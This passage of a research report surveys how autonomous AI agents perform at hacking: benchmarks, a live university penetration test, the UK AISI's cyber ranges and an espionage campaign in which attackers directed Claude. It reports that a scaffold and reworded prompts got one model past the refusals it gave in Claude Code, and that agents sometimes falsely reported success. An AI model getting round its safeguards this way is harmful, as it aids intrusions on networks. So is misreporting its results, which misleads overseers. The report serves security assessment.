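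The question is more pressing for the specially trained models. Phung and colleagues say they made sure their training data did not overlap with the benchmark. But the data includes write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines, which must cover many of the same techniques, and they accept that the gains may "partly reflect dataset artifacts rather than genuine reasoning ability".

Some evidence suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. Two of the real-world tasks use flaws published in 2024, and VulnBot solved one of them with Llama models whose knowledge ends in December 2023, so the models can't have memorised the answer. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that their method does not depend on prior knowledge of the flaw. But it is only one task, and the agent's workstation may already have held a working exploit for it.

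Models released after the benchmark don't necessarily score well. Qwen3-235B came out nine months after AutoPenBench and solved only four or five tasks on an average first attempt. If its training data included the solutions, they didn't help it much. Leaked solutions could still explain part of the high scores of GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Running the same agents on new tasks of similar difficulty, built around flaws published after the models' training data ends, would test this better.

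## How autonomous are AI attackers on harder tests and in real operations by late 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every attempt, without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test and reported the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two years earlier, GPT-4o working alone had solved 7 of AutoPenBench's 33 single-target tasks. There is much less evidence about real, defended networks, and people still made the key decisions in the best-known real campaign.

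### Web applications and single servers

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 web applications and related programs with critical flaws that entered the public catalogue in May and June 2024. An agent succeeds if it causes any one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading a secret database table or taking the site offline. It gets the application's address and the list of goals, and in one of the test's two versions it also gets the public description of the flaw. In both versions, it then works without human help.

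The researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. *CyberEvolver* lists the best agents as solving 10% of the tasks at pass@5 without the description and 12.5% with it. The original paper is inconsistent. Its introduction gives 13% with the description, which matches 12.5% after rounding, but its results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it.

On the lower figures, the description led to only one more solved task, whereas descriptions had greatly helped the agent that Fang and colleagues tested. This may be partly because CVE-Bench counts any successful attack, and one of the three agents sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. Over five attempts, that agent did better without descriptions than with them.

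In February 2026, OpenAI reported in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that the model scored 90% without descriptions. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks, but the model would have scored about 77% even if it had failed the other six. OpenAI also used the benchmark's first version. Auditors found errors in how that version judged success, which the second version corrected, so the 90% may include attacks that didn't really work. But GPT-4o's scores also come from the first version, and lenient grading is unlikely to explain such a large rise. A bigger worry is that the vulnerabilities in the tasks had been public for more than a year and a half, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

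Researchers reported a larger test of the same kind in June 2026, with 300 purpose-built servers and 19 models. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, according to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). Each server had one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones. The agents had general security tools but no information about each target, so they had to work out which service to attack. AutoPenBench's autonomous agent often failed to do this on the real-world tasks. More capable models generally did better, without special training in hacking.

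The agent still had to break into one machine that the researchers had made vulnerable. Tech Times rightly warns against reading 69.3% as the share of real servers that an agent could breach.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each participant got an ordinary student account and a workstation with standard security tools. The researchers compared ten hours of each participant's work and scored each finding on difficulty and seriousness.

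The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that splits up the work, writes instructions for sub-agents and reads their results, roughly as a person did for AutoPenBench's assisted agent. ARTEMIS works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing its context between them, much as the assisted agent did. A separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it.

The better of two ARTEMIS versions combined models from several companies. It came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The other version ran on GPT-5 alone and came seventh out of 15, with 5 false findings out of 11. Eight of the professionals submitted no false findings. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login, an error that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

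In the paper's abstract, some ARTEMIS versions cost $18 an hour and professional testers cost $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the time of the research team member who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it.

Nobody steered the agents towards particular flaws, so they worked autonomously in AutoPenBench's sense. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The ranking therefore measures how well the agents could find flaws when defenders didn't stop them. It is also rough, because it is based on only ten professionals and one run of each agent.

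The scaffold mattered a great deal on this network. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none when run in Cybench's agent. On Cybench's puzzles, however, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in Cybench's agent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Tests made of small, separate targets, such as AutoPenBench, can therefore miss differences that matter on a large network.

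The researchers also tested human hints on four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. The hints ranged from the machine's name to a detailed pointer, and with them the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise flaws and could usually carry out the attack. In AutoPenBench, help with carrying out the attack had seemed to matter at least as much as help with finding the flaw. The need for human help may have shifted towards knowing where to look, but four flaws are a small sample.

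### The UK's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must get through several machines in sequence. Experts build AISI's ranges as long chains of steps that start once the attacker has some access to the network. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and found that the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a failed attempt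 may partly reflect the limit.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The table includes its figures and the results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
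| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak route, so the models had to find a way in that nobody had planned.

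Both Astra models did so in every run that finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

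According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI saw the models get in by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's ranges before. AutoPenBench did not require anything like this, because its real-world tasks came with working exploits.

People still set the goal and supplied the environment, and a configuration error opened more of the internal systems to the models than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a protected network alone, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

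Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network is easier to search but offers fewer ways in. All 12 runs succeeded, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but they were all on the same network.

The evaluation firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested a wider range of targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation earlier. Despite its perfect score on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra still failed 62% of these challenges.

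### Real operations

Attackers rarely publish their logs, so the evidence about real operations comes mostly from the companies whose models they use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

The company estimated this division of work itself, and its estimate measures the share of the work rather than how much each part mattered. A one-minute decision by a person can save an agent hours of work in the wrong place. AutoPenBench's assisted agent also typed all the commands itself, so by that measure it did nearly all the work, yet it solved three times as many tasks as the agent without a person. The campaign shows that a few people can direct a large amount of automated hacking, but we can't tell from the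 percentages whether Claude could have run it without them.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, including exposed login details. Real systems are sometimes easier targets than Zero Energy, and an attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can look for the easy ones. Even so, Martin noted in late September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing security patches.

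One possible reason is that attackers don't have the versions of the Astra models that AISI tested, which had their cyber safeguards switched off. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refuses more requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors.

It is uncertain how well such safeguards hold against a determined attacker. In the university study, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying model without any refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold and the wording of the prompts. Their study used models from 2025, and newer safeguards may be harder to get around.

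OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its most serious level of cybersecurity risk, now includes independence from people. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition.

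### Defended networks

Autonomous agents look less capable in a review published in late 2026. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents can often manage the separate stages of an attack but lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages (Markovic, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, 2026). Agents also keep relying on outdated information and treat plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did when it falsely reported a successful login.

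This is hard to reconcile with 23 successes in 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, where the models had to keep track of such details for many hours. The most likely explanation is the age of the models tested, since few of the 111 studies can have used ones as recent as the Astra pair. The review's success rate for complete attacks, for example, comes from PentestEval, which dates from 2025. The review's diagnosis probably still applies to many of the cheaper and older models that people use.

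The review also cites Incalmo, a research system that had largely overcome the problem in the laboratory. It reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing system did so in 3. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the university network, it stalled while surveying the machines and reported no flaws, which they blame on its rigid plan of tasks. The two tests had different goals and may have used different versions of Incalmo, but a high score on simulated networks did not guarantee success on a real one.

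Part of the difficulty is that tests quickly become too easy. In July 2026, the co-founder of a company that sells AI security testing said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, as Constantin reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026). That is a vendor's claim, but the Zero Energy range fits the pattern. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Once models reach 100%, a test can no longer measure further improvement.

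The more serious gap is that no security team blocked the agents in either test. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. The university had a team, but it let the agents through. A 15-hour attack gives an alert team plenty of time to notice the attacker and cut it off, and an agent that has never had to hide may be easy to detect. Current models might equally be good at avoiding detection if told to, and neither test can settle this. The review recommends that future tests record which alerts an agent sets off and, where response times are part of the experiment, how quickly the defenders react.
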